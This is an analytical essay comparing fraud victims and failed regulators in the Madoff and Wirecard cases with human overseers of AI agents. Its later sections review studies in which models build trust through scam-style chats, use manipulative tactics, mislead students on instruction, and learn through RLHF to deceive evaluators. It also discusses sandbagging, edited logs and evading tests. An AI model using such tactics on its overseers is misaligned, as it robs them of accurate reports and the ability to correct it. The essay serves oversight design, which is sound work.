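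Some payment holds worked. When one customer tried to make five small payments to the same new recipient in a day, the bank prevented further losses by holding the last two. In another case, an employee sent a customer case studies of romance scams, and by the time the employee phoned again, the customer had begun to see the resemblance. Other staff helped customers run image searches that disproved the swindler's story. Like the hold and the case studies, these searches gave victims evidence that the swindler did not control.

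Other interventions failed because staff accepted what customers told them. One customer said a partner in the military could only receive cryptocurrency in Iraq, and showed staff screenshots of the conversations. Staff approved the payment, and the bank missed the fraud in four interventions. Another customer made 15 payments abroad totalling £190,000, supposedly for a property, and nobody asked for documents or asked why the money was going to accounts in several names.

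The banks' software had a similar weakness. The small early payments that win a victim's confidence also led the software to treat the recipient as trusted, which made it less likely to flag later payments. One customer made 403 payments in a year and lost over £72,000.

The FCA chose only cases in which a fraud had succeeded, so its review can't show how often holds work. Evidence on shop staff is also mostly anecdotal. A Walmart employee warned one of Langton and colleagues' interviewees about gift-card scams, much as a shop assistant stopped Daniel, the dentist. In a survey described in the FINRA Foundation's *New Fraud Research*, intervention by businesses was among the things that strengthened people's defences. These employees all stand between the victim and the payment, and they haven't spent weeks hearing the swindler's story.

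### The price of overruling the victim

Warnings leave the choice to the customer, but they are least effective when a scammer has already won the customer's trust. Holds and blocks can still work in those cases. Hanoch and colleagues report that police in Singapore can temporarily freeze a victim's account while they investigate, whether or not the victim agrees.

Holding flagged payments inconveniences many honest customers. With the invented figures above, a bank that holds every flagged payment delays about 83 honest payments for each fraudulent one. If its staff then talk only half the victims out of paying, it delays about 167 honest payments for each fraud it stops. Most of those delays are a nuisance, but one might hold up a house purchase or a hospital bill.

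Intervening also limits customers' autonomy. Adults are entitled to spend their money unwisely, and a bank clerk's doubts about somebody's partner may be mistaken. The FCA notes that firms struggle to tell some romance frauds from real relationships that have broken down. A short hold is still fairly easy to defend, since a deceived person isn't making the choice they think they are, and the customer can still pay later if the story turns out to be true.

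This defence gets weaker the longer the restrictions last. One bank in the review closed a victim's account after everything else had failed, and Mr Lee's children moved him to another city and applied for guardianship. Closing an account may not end the fraud, because some victims open another elsewhere.

But deferring to the victim can also be very expensive. One victim's father told a local branch about the fraud and his child's vulnerabilities, but the branch took no action. The fraud went on for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000. The FCA now tells firms that it may be right to talk to a relative without formal authorisation if there are signs of fraud or coercion.

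### Delays, outside contacts and reports for overseers

Organisations that employ people to oversee AI agents can use holds more freely than banks can. An overseer approves an agent's actions on the organisation's behalf, so a delay doesn't interfere with the overseer's private decisions. The remaining drawback is slower work, which the organisation can limit by delaying only actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, releasing a model or granting new access.

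The delay should include an outside check, such as comparing the system's account with a backup or an independent log, or phoning the team that supposedly gave permission. Asking overseers to write down why they approved something is a weak safeguard, since a deceived overseer can repeat the system's false reason, believing it. In a real emergency, someone other than the overseer should be able to end the delay early.

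Approval tools can also repeat the banks' mistake with trusted recipients. If a tool stops asking about a type of action after an overseer has approved a few harmless instances, the overseer is more likely to miss a harmful one later.

Sunk costs and hope could affect overseers too. Suppose an agent has damaged a database and asks for wider access to repair it. The overseer who approved the original change has a strong motive to agree, because a successful repair would undo the mistake. The woman whom "customer support" asked for £5,000 was in a very similar position. It would be sensible to pass the decision to someone who has no loss to recover.

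Each overseer also needs a contact outside the team who has no stake in the project and has not spent weeks with the system. The contact should be easy to reach both before an approval and after a mistake, and should accept other people's concerns about the overseer's judgment. The father's warning failed because it reached people who would not act on it, so the contact needs the power to pause an approval. A second, independent approval is another safeguard.

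None of this helps if overseers hide their mistakes. AARP and the FINRA Foundation argue that the way people talk about fraud adds to victims' shame, for example by saying that someone "was duped" rather than that a criminal stole their savings. In *AARP FINRA Foundation Team Up to Address Victim Blaming in Financial Fraud*, Gerri Walsh, the foundation's president, says that less shame can give victims the confidence to report. This is plausible, but it rests more on interviews and experience than on experiments. Langton and DeLiema advise social workers to be firm and direct about the danger without blaming the victim.

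An organisation can treat being deceived differently from hiding it. An overseer who reports a bad approval within the hour gives colleagues a chance to revoke the agent's access and check whether it has tried the same thing on them, so the organisation should count the report as good work. It can still discipline anyone who bypasses a delay or hides what happened, which addresses the concern a manager might have that people who never face blame will become careless.

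## When professional watchdogs are deceived

Regulators and auditors are supposed to doubt what companies tell them, so they resemble AI overseers more than most fraud victims do. Swindlers have fooled them too, sometimes for years. Official inquiries have examined in unusual detail how regulators and auditors missed the Ponzi scheme of the American financier Bernard Madoff and the false accounts of the German payments company Wirecard.

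### The complaints about Madoff

Madoff ran a well-known and genuine share-dealing business in New York. He also managed money for clients, and claimed to earn them steady returns by buying shares in large companies and limiting the losses with options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. The trades in their accounts were fictitious. He confessed in December 2008. David Kotz, inspector general of the SEC, the American securities regulator, then spent eight months finding out why the agency had not caught him.

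*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), submitted to the Senate, reports that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and knew of two press articles from 2001 that questioned his returns. Some of the complaints were very specific. In 2003 a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was really trading options in the volume he claimed. In 2004 SEC examiners found emails at another firm, whose staff had concluded that he must be misrepresenting his options trading because the exchange's volume was too small and he could not conceivably find enough trading partners elsewhere. In 2005 Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the SEC the latest version of a complaint he had first made in 2000. It listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

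The SEC carried out three examinations (inspections of a firm's business) and two investigations by its enforcement lawyers. Kotz found that the agency never verified Madoff's trading through an independent third party.

| Inquiry | What prompted it | What staff looked into | The independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination and investigation | Suspicion that an associate of Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme | The associate | Staff got the share depository's records from Madoff, not from the depository |
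| 2004 examination, Washington | The hedge fund manager's complaint | Front-running (trading ahead of customers' large orders) | Staff drafted a request for data to NASD, the industry's own regulator, but never sent it |
| 2005 examination, New York | The emails | Front-running, and favouring some accounts over others | Barclays, which Madoff had named, reported no recent trades in his account, and nobody followed this up |
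| 2005–07 investigation, New York | Markopolos's complaint | Whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser, and what client funds told their investors | NASD reported that he held no options on a particular date, and staff took no further steps |

### How Madoff handled the examiners

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), conducted by outside consultants, examines the 2004 and 2005 examinations in detail. Madoff told the examiners that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". One examiner had noted the question of who was on the other side of the options trades, but the team dropped the subject when Madoff said he had stopped using options in January 2004. His answer contradicted emails and articles the team already had. He became angry when examiners asked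 for certain documents. He was vague about how his trades were executed, but the examiners still relied on what he said.

The examiners noticed problems but mostly raised them with Madoff himself. The woman with the missing cat made the same mistake when she raised her doubts with the supposed veterinary clinic.

The two examinations overlapped, and neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of them. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his business, and Kotz found that this reassured people who might otherwise have stayed away.

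The consultants later compared one client fund's account statements with independent trading data, which the examiners had not done. They checked 14 of the 44 stocks that Madoff had supposedly traded for the fund over a few days in March 2005. For every stock on every day, the fund's supposed trades exceeded all the trading that Madoff's firm had reported. The Washington examiners told Kotz's office that reviewing this kind of data would have taken too long.

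### How one weak check supported the next

Meaghan Cheung, a branch chief at the SEC, helped lead the investigation of Markopolos's complaint. Her lawyers' defence, Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, is one-sided, but it gives a good idea of how the case looked at the time. Her team asked the examiners who had just been to Madoff's office. They said the visit had disproved most of the allegations, and that Markopolos didn't know the trades took place in Europe. Fairfield Greenwich, Madoff's largest client, said it audited him regularly and had confirmed he held its money. Cheung had few staff and many other cases, so it seemed reasonable to rely on the examiners and Fairfield.

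Neither answer was good evidence that the trades existed. The examiners' belief in European trading seems to have come from Madoff. Fairfield Greenwich had its own money invested with him and depended on the arrangement for its income. Meanwhile, other investors were taking comfort from the SEC's examinations. Because the SEC was itself relying on an investor's confidence, what looked like several independent opinions involved very little independent checking. Bringing in new people does little good if they inherit the previous team's conclusions.

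Some SEC staff knew that Madoff was lying. Claims Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes an email of 16 May 2006, in which an investigator wrote that the team was not telling anybody it had found anything improper "(except for his lies to us, of course)". Three days later Madoff testified under oath. Cheung's lawyers say she did not think he committed perjury, and that she saw his incomplete response to a request for documents as typical, because many firms read such requests narrowly. This is a fair point about the documents, since evasiveness is weak evidence of fraud if honest firms are often evasive. But outright lies should be much rarer among honest firms, so the same reasoning is a poor excuse for ignoring them.

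The investigation ended with Madoff agreeing to register as an investment adviser. The closing recommendation recorded no evidence of fraud.

### Wirecard

In June 2020 Wirecard, then one of the 30 companies in Germany's main share index, announced that €1.9 billion was missing. The money was supposedly in trust accounts in the Philippines and probably never existed, according to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany's Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021). A parliamentary inquiry blamed the finance minister and the auditor, EY, among others.

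EY had certified Wirecard's accounts for years. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that from 2016 to 2018 EY accepted documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee as evidence of large sums in a Singapore bank, without asking the bank. According to official answers published by Fabio De Masi, then a member of the German parliament, EY reported false balance confirmations to the authorities only in June 2020. Lothar Binding, another member, points out in *Wirecard Newsletter 1* (2020) that many others had relied on the certified accounts, including banks, investors, the stock exchange and BaFin, the German financial regulator.

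BaFin also acted against the people who doubted Wirecard. After the Financial Times published allegations about the company's accounting in early 2019, BaFin banned new short sales of Wirecard shares (bets that the price would fall) for two months. It then filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, on suspicion of market manipulation. Munich prosecutors had passed BaFin a warning from Wirecard about a planned attack on the shares. In *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus*, an article on the inquiry's final report, Landgraf describes the link between the prosecutors and BaFin as fatal.

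BaFin had some reason for suspicion, since short sellers gain from bad news. But they could still be right, and the way to find out was to check the accounts. BaFin and the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body that shared the work, did examine them. The *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found that they should have extended this examination much sooner to the part of the business the press had questioned, which they did only in October 2019.

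### Personal and organisational causes

The most clearly psychological explanation for the Madoff failure is that SEC staff deferred to a respected man. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Kotz told senators junior staff were "too trusting" and that many people didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme. Madoff agreed, saying in a prison interview reported by the Philadelphia television station 6abc that he had "too much credibility" with SEC officials. He is not a reliable witness, though, and Cheung's lawyers deny that his reputation affected her team. Kotz also found no sign that senior officials had interfered.

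Deference can't be the whole explanation, because several private firms that also knew Madoff's reputation looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. But their decision was easier, because they could keep their money without proving anything, whereas a regulator who acts on doubts may end up accusing someone.

Both sets of regulators feared making a false accusation, and organisational rules made it hard for them to act. The New York examiners believed they might face legal liability if they contacted the funds that had invested with Madoff. Cheung's lawyers cite the SEC's confidentiality policy, since news of an investigation can harm an innocent firm. In Germany, BaFin and FREP had to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but they thought this required strong evidence, and ESMA concluded that they may have lacked the power to demand it.

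A watchdog can justify quietly checking a firm on much weaker suspicion than it would need to accuse the firm. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *B* the harm prevented by acting on a real fraud, and *C* the harm done by accusing an honest firm. An accusation is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *B* and *C* are equal, *p* must exceed 50 percent. A quiet check that would reveal any fraud is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than *K*, the burden of the check. If *K* is 1 percent of *B* (an invented figure), a suspicion of just over 1 percent is enough. Asking a depository for its records is such a check, because it accuses nobody.

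Narrow remits were an organisational problem. The Washington team looked for front-running because that was its area of expertise, although the complaint that prompted the examination never mentioned it. Specialists elsewhere in the office would have known to verify that the assets existed, but nobody asked them. In Germany, FREP examined companies' accounts first, and BaFin could take over only if it had substantial doubts about the examination. FREP gave BaFin too little information to form such doubts. Germany has since ended this arrangement and given all the work to BaFin, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

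Inexperience explains less of these failures than one might expect. Kotz describes the SEC teams as relatively inexperienced, but Cheung's lawyers reply that her team included an examiner with a trading background whom a senior colleague considered one of the most knowledgeable. ESMA found the staff of both German bodies highly skilled and well trained, and they missed the fraud too. The Madoff teams lacked the knowledge their case required, which is mostly the fault of whoever picked them.

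Levine argues that a contradiction can make people stop believing what they hear. Madoff's examiners met plenty of contradictions, but a plausible answer often settled their doubts. This was one reason they relied on Madoff's own evidence. The other was that no rule required them to look elsewhere. The SEC Office of Inspector General made 37 recommendations, and the examinations office accepted all of them. One requires examiners to verify a sample of trades or balances with third parties whenever there are specific allegations of fraud. Another has a senior official from outside the team review the examination plan.

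A rule like this has a big advantage over telling staff to be more sceptical, because it works even if they trust the person they are examining. But it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the result. The SEC received answers from both Barclays and NASD that should have alarmed it, and it needed someone whose job was to explain those answers before the case could close.

### Hindsight and the choice of famous cases

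Reports written after a collapse make the warning signs look clearer than they were. The consultants who compared Madoff's statements with the trading data already knew there was a fraud to find. ESMA's reviewers knew about this danger and challenged one another on it, but nobody can entirely set aside knowledge of the outcome. Kotz is confident that following up the requests to third parties would have exposed Madoff. It probably would have, though Madoff was ready to claim that the trading took place in Europe, and someone would have had to check that too.

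The watchdogs' lack of hindsight doesn't fully excuse them, because some people reached the right conclusion before the fraud was exposed. Markopolos had put it in writing, and the private firms had declined to invest.

The choice of cases is a harder problem. The SEC receives hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and no inquiry reviews the examinations in which staff accepted a vague answer from a firm that turned out to be honest. We therefore know that skipping an independent check was disastrous twice, but not how often it does any harm. We also can't learn from these cases how many frauds ordinary scrutiny catches, or how many examinations the SEC would have to give up to do the rest more thoroughly.

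### When the AI system supplies the evidence

An overseer often judges an AI agent's work from the agent's own summary, its explanation of a failed test, or a log that it could have edited. In 1992, SEC staff asked for the right records but got them from Madoff. An overseer makes much the same mistake by relying on test results that an agent copied into its report, instead of running the tests again or opening a log that the agent can't change.

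Earlier approvals need the same care. Suppose an evaluator accepts a model's innocent explanation for an odd result, and a second evaluator passes the next version partly because the first one passed. Both approvals then rely at least partly on an explanation that nobody has tested. It would help if overseers recorded with every approval which facts they had checked independently and which came from the system.

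An AI system's developer can also be the party being examined. An outside assessor who depends on the developer for documents, test results and access is in a position like EY's, even if the system itself is honest.

Unlike financial regulators, overseers can usually check a system's claims quietly, without writing to foreign banks or damaging an innocent firm's reputation. A false alarm may still delay a release and annoy colleagues.

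The comparison is weakest where there is nothing outside the system to check. Real share trades leave records with other parties, which is why Madoff's lie was so easy to test. An overseer can similarly check whether an agent deleted a file, but it is much harder to find out why, or whether a model did badly on a test on purpose. Independent records therefore protect overseers better against false reports of what a system did than against false explanations of why. An overseer should probably refuse an action that would be acceptable only because of an explanation nobody can check.

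## What AI systems do to trust and decisions, and where they differ from a swindler

Madoff deflected regulators with vague answers, anger and his own paperwork. Researchers have started to measure whether AI systems can also win trust and change decisions, mostly in experiments lasting between a minute and a month with students and members of the public. Newer models have overtaken nearly all the ones they tested. Today's models could be more persuasive because they argue better, or less misleading if developers have made them more honest.

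### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed insiders from scam compounds, also tested whether a language model could do the compounds' trust-building work. They told participants to expect a week of WhatsApp chats with two people, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was really an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent split its replies into short bursts, added typos, waited before answering and got back in touch after long silences. The human partners had six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

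On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46 percent did so for the AI, compared with 18 percent for the human. Participants also rated the AI higher on a combined trust scale (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. One woman asked whether her new friend was using AI to write such caring answers, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted that.

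Only 22 of the 32 people who began the study finished it, so the percentages represent about ten people against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, which could explain some of the difference. The human partners also lacked the experience of real scammers, and users risked almost nothing by installing a free app. The study is decent evidence that an AI system can keep up a friendship with unsuspecting people for a week, but weak evidence that it does so better than a skilled swindler.

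Overseers know they are dealing with an AI system, so the disguise doesn't matter for them, but the attentiveness might. Participants described a good listener who was always pleasant, and an AI system can be like that with an overseer all day without getting tired.

### A month of daily conversation

In a much larger trial, people knew they were talking to an AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults chat with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make some versions "relationship-seeking" and others cold and formal, and assigned people to versions at random. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions and showed a personal interest in the user.

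In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Meanwhile, people grew more attached. The sadness they reported when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warm ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. About 23 percent of participants became more attached to the AI while enjoying it less. Attachment was strongest to moderately warm versions, since extreme warmth put people off.

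The trial didn't test whether attached people would approve something they should refuse. The closest measure was reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, and warmth raised it by less than 3 points out of 100. The topic had a larger effect, as people who discussed their emotions relied on the AI about 9 points more than people who discussed politics. An overseer's working conversations are probably more like the political ones, so a month of them may produce little attachment. But if attachment does form, a one-day evaluation of the system would miss it.

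### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, studied decisions directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They then either talked to the model, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their view again and could back it with money, for example by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

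In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics and found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies in the first condition and 8.8 percent in the second.

More manipulation didn't reliably change more minds. On policy, the model outdid the cards on most measures whether or not it was instructed to manipulate, with no significant difference between the two conditions. In the finance studies, the instruction to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held, but not to reverse it or to invest their bonus. On health, the instruction did make people more likely to reverse their view. Without the instruction, the model was worse than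 the cards at strengthening views people already held.

There are several plausible reasons for this. Some tactics may backfire, since people changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may have turned to guilt because the person was already resisting. The studies also counted any change of mind as a success, whether or not the model had brought it about fairly, so if ordinary argument produces most of these changes, extra pressure will add little.

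Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found that ordinary argument from an AI can be very persuasive. To learn why conversations with AI had already reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, they ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect survived when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, roughly halved the length of the replies, or replaced the exchange with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

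That is encouraging because it suggests that people respond to reasons. But false facts can persuade in the same way when the listener can't check them. The eight tactics in the Google DeepMind studies also leave out selective evidence and most false statements of fact, which the Madoff and Wirecard frauds relied on heavily. Counting the pressure tactics in an AI system's messages would therefore be a poor way to measure the danger to an overseer.

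The nine studies also found that results in one domain did not predict results in another, and that people in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. None of the domains resembled oversight work. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has nonetheless added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks in its models.

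### A good record can mislead

Overseers usually come to trust a system because of its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a record affects what people believe next. In the first three experiments, psychology students answered 30 tricky questions on subjects like physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the third experiment, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for a wrong one in all four. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against a correct answer, which students had given with an average confidence of 95 percent.

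Half the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the rest did not. The table gives the share who abandoned their correct answer in the fifth conversation.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. The students couldn't tell that the model had been wrong four times, so they had no reason to trust it less. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, the fifth question was one the student was unsure about. A model that had been wrong every time before that question persuaded 89 percent of students, and one that had been right every time persuaded 90 percent.

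Feedback protected students from a model with a bad record, but those who had seen a model get its first four answers right were the easiest to mislead. A fake trading platform builds trust in a similar way when it allows a small withdrawal before taking a large deposit. The students had better evidence than the platform's victims, because the four answers really were correct, but they were wrong to rely on those answers when judging a fifth that nobody had checked.

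Unlike a swindler, the model didn't have to build trust over weeks. Students' trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, people went along with AI advisers 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time.

Students were also bad at judging why a model was wrong. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, those with the always-wrong model thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead students. An overseer who mistakes deception for error may correct that one answer but keep trusting the system's explanations.

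These results probably overstate the risk to a careful overseer. In the first experiment, the conversations lasted just over a minute on average, little was at stake, and the researchers had told students not to look anything up. Knowledge also helped students resist wrong answers. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, which were about questions the students felt sure of, the model persuaded them 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. Still, 57 percent is high, and overseers often have to judge work they understand less well than the system does.

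### How approval can teach a model to mislead

The model in those experiments misled students because the researchers told it to. Training can also lead a model to mislead people without such an instruction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters approve of some wrong answers, the training rewards those answers too.

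In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who check a model's answers. They trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

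Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent. Their overall error rate rose from 43 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. The share of faulty programs that the students accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

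The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Their programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some programs were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen without a plan to deceive. Suppose a model can respond in two ways to a question it can't answer. It can admit that it doesn't know, or it can give a confident answer with an invented quotation. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Under ideal training, the odds of inventing rather than admitting become

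odds before × exp((*a* − *b*) ÷ *β*).

Here *a* is the average approval for invented answers, *b* is the average approval for honest admissions, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model starts by inventing answers 5 percent of the time, raters approve 60 percent of inventions and 20 percent of admissions, and *β* is 0.1. The odds of inventing an answer grow about 55-fold, and the model ends up inventing 74 percent of the time. If raters check the quotations and approve only 15 percent of inventions, the share falls to about 3 percent.

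The formula has no term for truth, which affects the outcome only through the raters, so the model learns to repeat their mistakes. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had caught a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these models. A search for signs of deliberate deception may therefore miss a model that has only learned what people approve of.

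The experiment did make it easy for the models to mislead people. The checkers had little time, and the programming models earned their reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this rule because a pilot study had found that checkers typically wrote only two or three simple tests. A company that rewarded models for passing thorough tests would presumably get better programs.

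Developers have since shifted much of their training to tasks that a computer can score, such as mathematics and code. A persuasive explanation doesn't raise the score on these tasks, but a model can still learn to pass an incomplete test, as these programming models did. Human approval still shapes how models talk to people, and Williams and colleagues found that training on feedback from simulated users could teach a model to single out the gullible ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect people's preferences after single conversations, when a warm manner is most appealing. They compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the newer ones were more relationship-seeking. That fits their explanation, though the comparison can't show what caused the trend.

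A habit learned in training is in some ways easier to deal with than a plan, because it doesn't depend on a valuable opportunity. Comparing the system's answers with the truth in ordinary work should reveal it.

### Comparing an AI system with a swindler

The table compares a swindler running a long con with an AI system that misleads its overseer.

| | Swindler | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of patience | Each week costs labour and risks discovery | Waiting costs almost nothing, but discovery is still a risk |
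| Memory | Notes, scripts and handovers between staff | Potentially every past exchange, if the operator allows it |
| Simultaneous targets | Dozens of conversations per worker | As many overseers as the operator connects to it |
| Motive | Money | Perhaps none, or a goal that the developer never intended |
| The other person's role | Usually expects honesty | Has a duty to doubt |
| Records | Tries to move to a private channel | The operator can log every message and action |
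| Tests | The victim can't replay the relationship | The operator can repeat the same situation many times |
| Resets | The victim can't make the swindler forget | The operator can erase the memory or restore an older version |

The AI system mostly has the advantage in the first three rows, although memory may matter less than it seems. In the British trial, people could tell when the model remembered their earlier chats, but its memory had little effect on how attached they became. Memory could still help a system learn which explanations a particular overseer accepts.

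Copies of one model share the same habits, so a trick that works on one overseer may work on many. But if one overseer catches the trick, the operator learns something about every copy, whereas catching one human scammer reveals little about the next.

Investigators often find fraud by tracing the money. A system that manipulates people out of learned habit gains nothing they could trace, so an overseer who looks for a motive may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to find. An overseer's duty to doubt helps, but only a little. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people whose jobs involve detecting lies did no better at it than others, and Madoff's examiners missed his fraud even though they had a duty to doubt him.

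The defenders' advantages are in the last three rows. An operator can run the same situation 300 times, while a fraud victim can't replay a relationship to see whether the swindler's story changes. If the system never misleads anyone in those runs, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that it would mislead someone in fewer than 1 percent of similar cases. This estimate holds only if the runs resemble real use and the system doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Logs help only if somebody reads them, and they don't record what the overseer was thinking.

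Overseers still remember their dealings with a system after its memory is erased. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of AI companions to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it began to converge on their views of their own companions. These people had chosen to have AI companions, so engineers may well react differently. But the finding suggests an overseer could carry trust, deserved or not, from one system to the next.

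### Is manipulation a hard route for an AI system?

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI system would achieve much by manipulating its overseers. People's minds are usually hard to change. Political advertising changes few votes for the money spent, and the foot-in-the-door technique has only a small average effect. Laboratory studies mostly record what people say a few minutes later, when little is at stake. In the Google DeepMind studies, the manipulative tactics had no significant association with what people did afterwards.

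A system with a harmful goal might also have easier options than persuasion. It could exploit a software flaw, or hide a harmful change in a long program where it might go unread. Trying to persuade someone leaves a written record and may alert that person if it fails.

These points are evidence against dramatic manipulation, in which a wary expert comes to believe something outlandish. They are weaker evidence against ordinary manipulation, in which an overseer approves a harmful action after accepting that one request is routine. That is much easier to bring about than a change in someone's politics. Average effects can also be misleading when a system can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. Fraud is hugely profitable even though most people turn swindlers away.

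The easier options often still depend on persuasion. If a reviewer notices the odd lines in the program and asks about them, the system has to give an explanation the reviewer will accept. A model that has learned to please its graders also hasn't chosen manipulation over an alternative, so the existence of easier options is no reason to expect it to stop manipulating people.

The sceptics are probably right that few overseers will be talked into something they know is wrong. The greater danger seems to be that overseers will accept a plausible account of something they haven't checked, as many students did within minutes and financial regulators did for years.

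We don't know how often this would happen to experienced staff, because there is little or no evidence on experts who work with the same AI system for months. The longest of these experiments lasted four weeks and involved the general public. The experienced readers and programmers had only minutes for each case. With long experience, overseers could become harder to mislead because they learn where a system tends to go wrong, or easier to mislead because they have seen it be right so many times.

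## Training overseers

Training might make overseers harder to mislead, but hardly anyone has tested this on people who check AI systems for a living. Researchers have tried to teach investors, bank customers and office workers to recognise deception, and enough of these attempts have failed that organisations can learn from them what to avoid.

### Forewarning

Forewarning means telling people about a deceptive tactic before they meet it. Much of the thinking behind it comes from the American psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in the early 1960s. He argued that people who meet a weak version of an argument and learn how to answer it can better resist a strong version later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease by exposing it to a weakened germ. He tested this on beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as the benefits of brushing one's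 teeth. People who had read weak attacks on a belief, along with answers to them, held on to it better than people who had read only arguments in its favour.

On this theory, a warning has to make people realise that someone may try to mislead them, so that they take the trouble to prepare. It also has to give them an answer to the misleading claims. A poster with the words "Beware of scams" does only the first.

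McGuire wanted people to keep beliefs they already held. Overseers have a harder task, because they must also stay open to good reasons to change their minds.

### A short lesson and a reminder

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2021), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 American adults to watch a three-minute video about investment fraud, read a text with the same content, or receive no lesson. The lesson covered the five sales tactics in FINRA's public advice, including phantom riches and scarcity. Participants then rated how likely they were to invest in two fraudulent offers, adapted from real ones, and one legitimate offer from a large brokerage firm.

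Three months later, half of those who had taken the lesson took it again in the other format. Six months after the start, everyone rated a larger set of offers. The table shows average willingness to invest, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Fraudulent offers | Legitimate offers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away, no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Straight away, text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Straight away, video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
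| Six months, no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months, one lesson | 5.6–5.7 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Six months, lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first, the lesson put people off the fraudulent offers far more than the legitimate one. But after six months, a single lesson had no detectable effect, and even with the reminder only about a quarter of the original effect remained. In the journal version, Burke and colleagues (2022) conclude that the effects last at least three months "if, and only if, a reminder is provided".

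The "only if" is slightly too strong. People who got the reminder had taken their latest lesson three months before the final test, and the others had taken theirs six months before. The effect of a single lesson might also have lasted three months, but nobody took a test then. This hardly matters in practice, because both readings support repeating the lesson.

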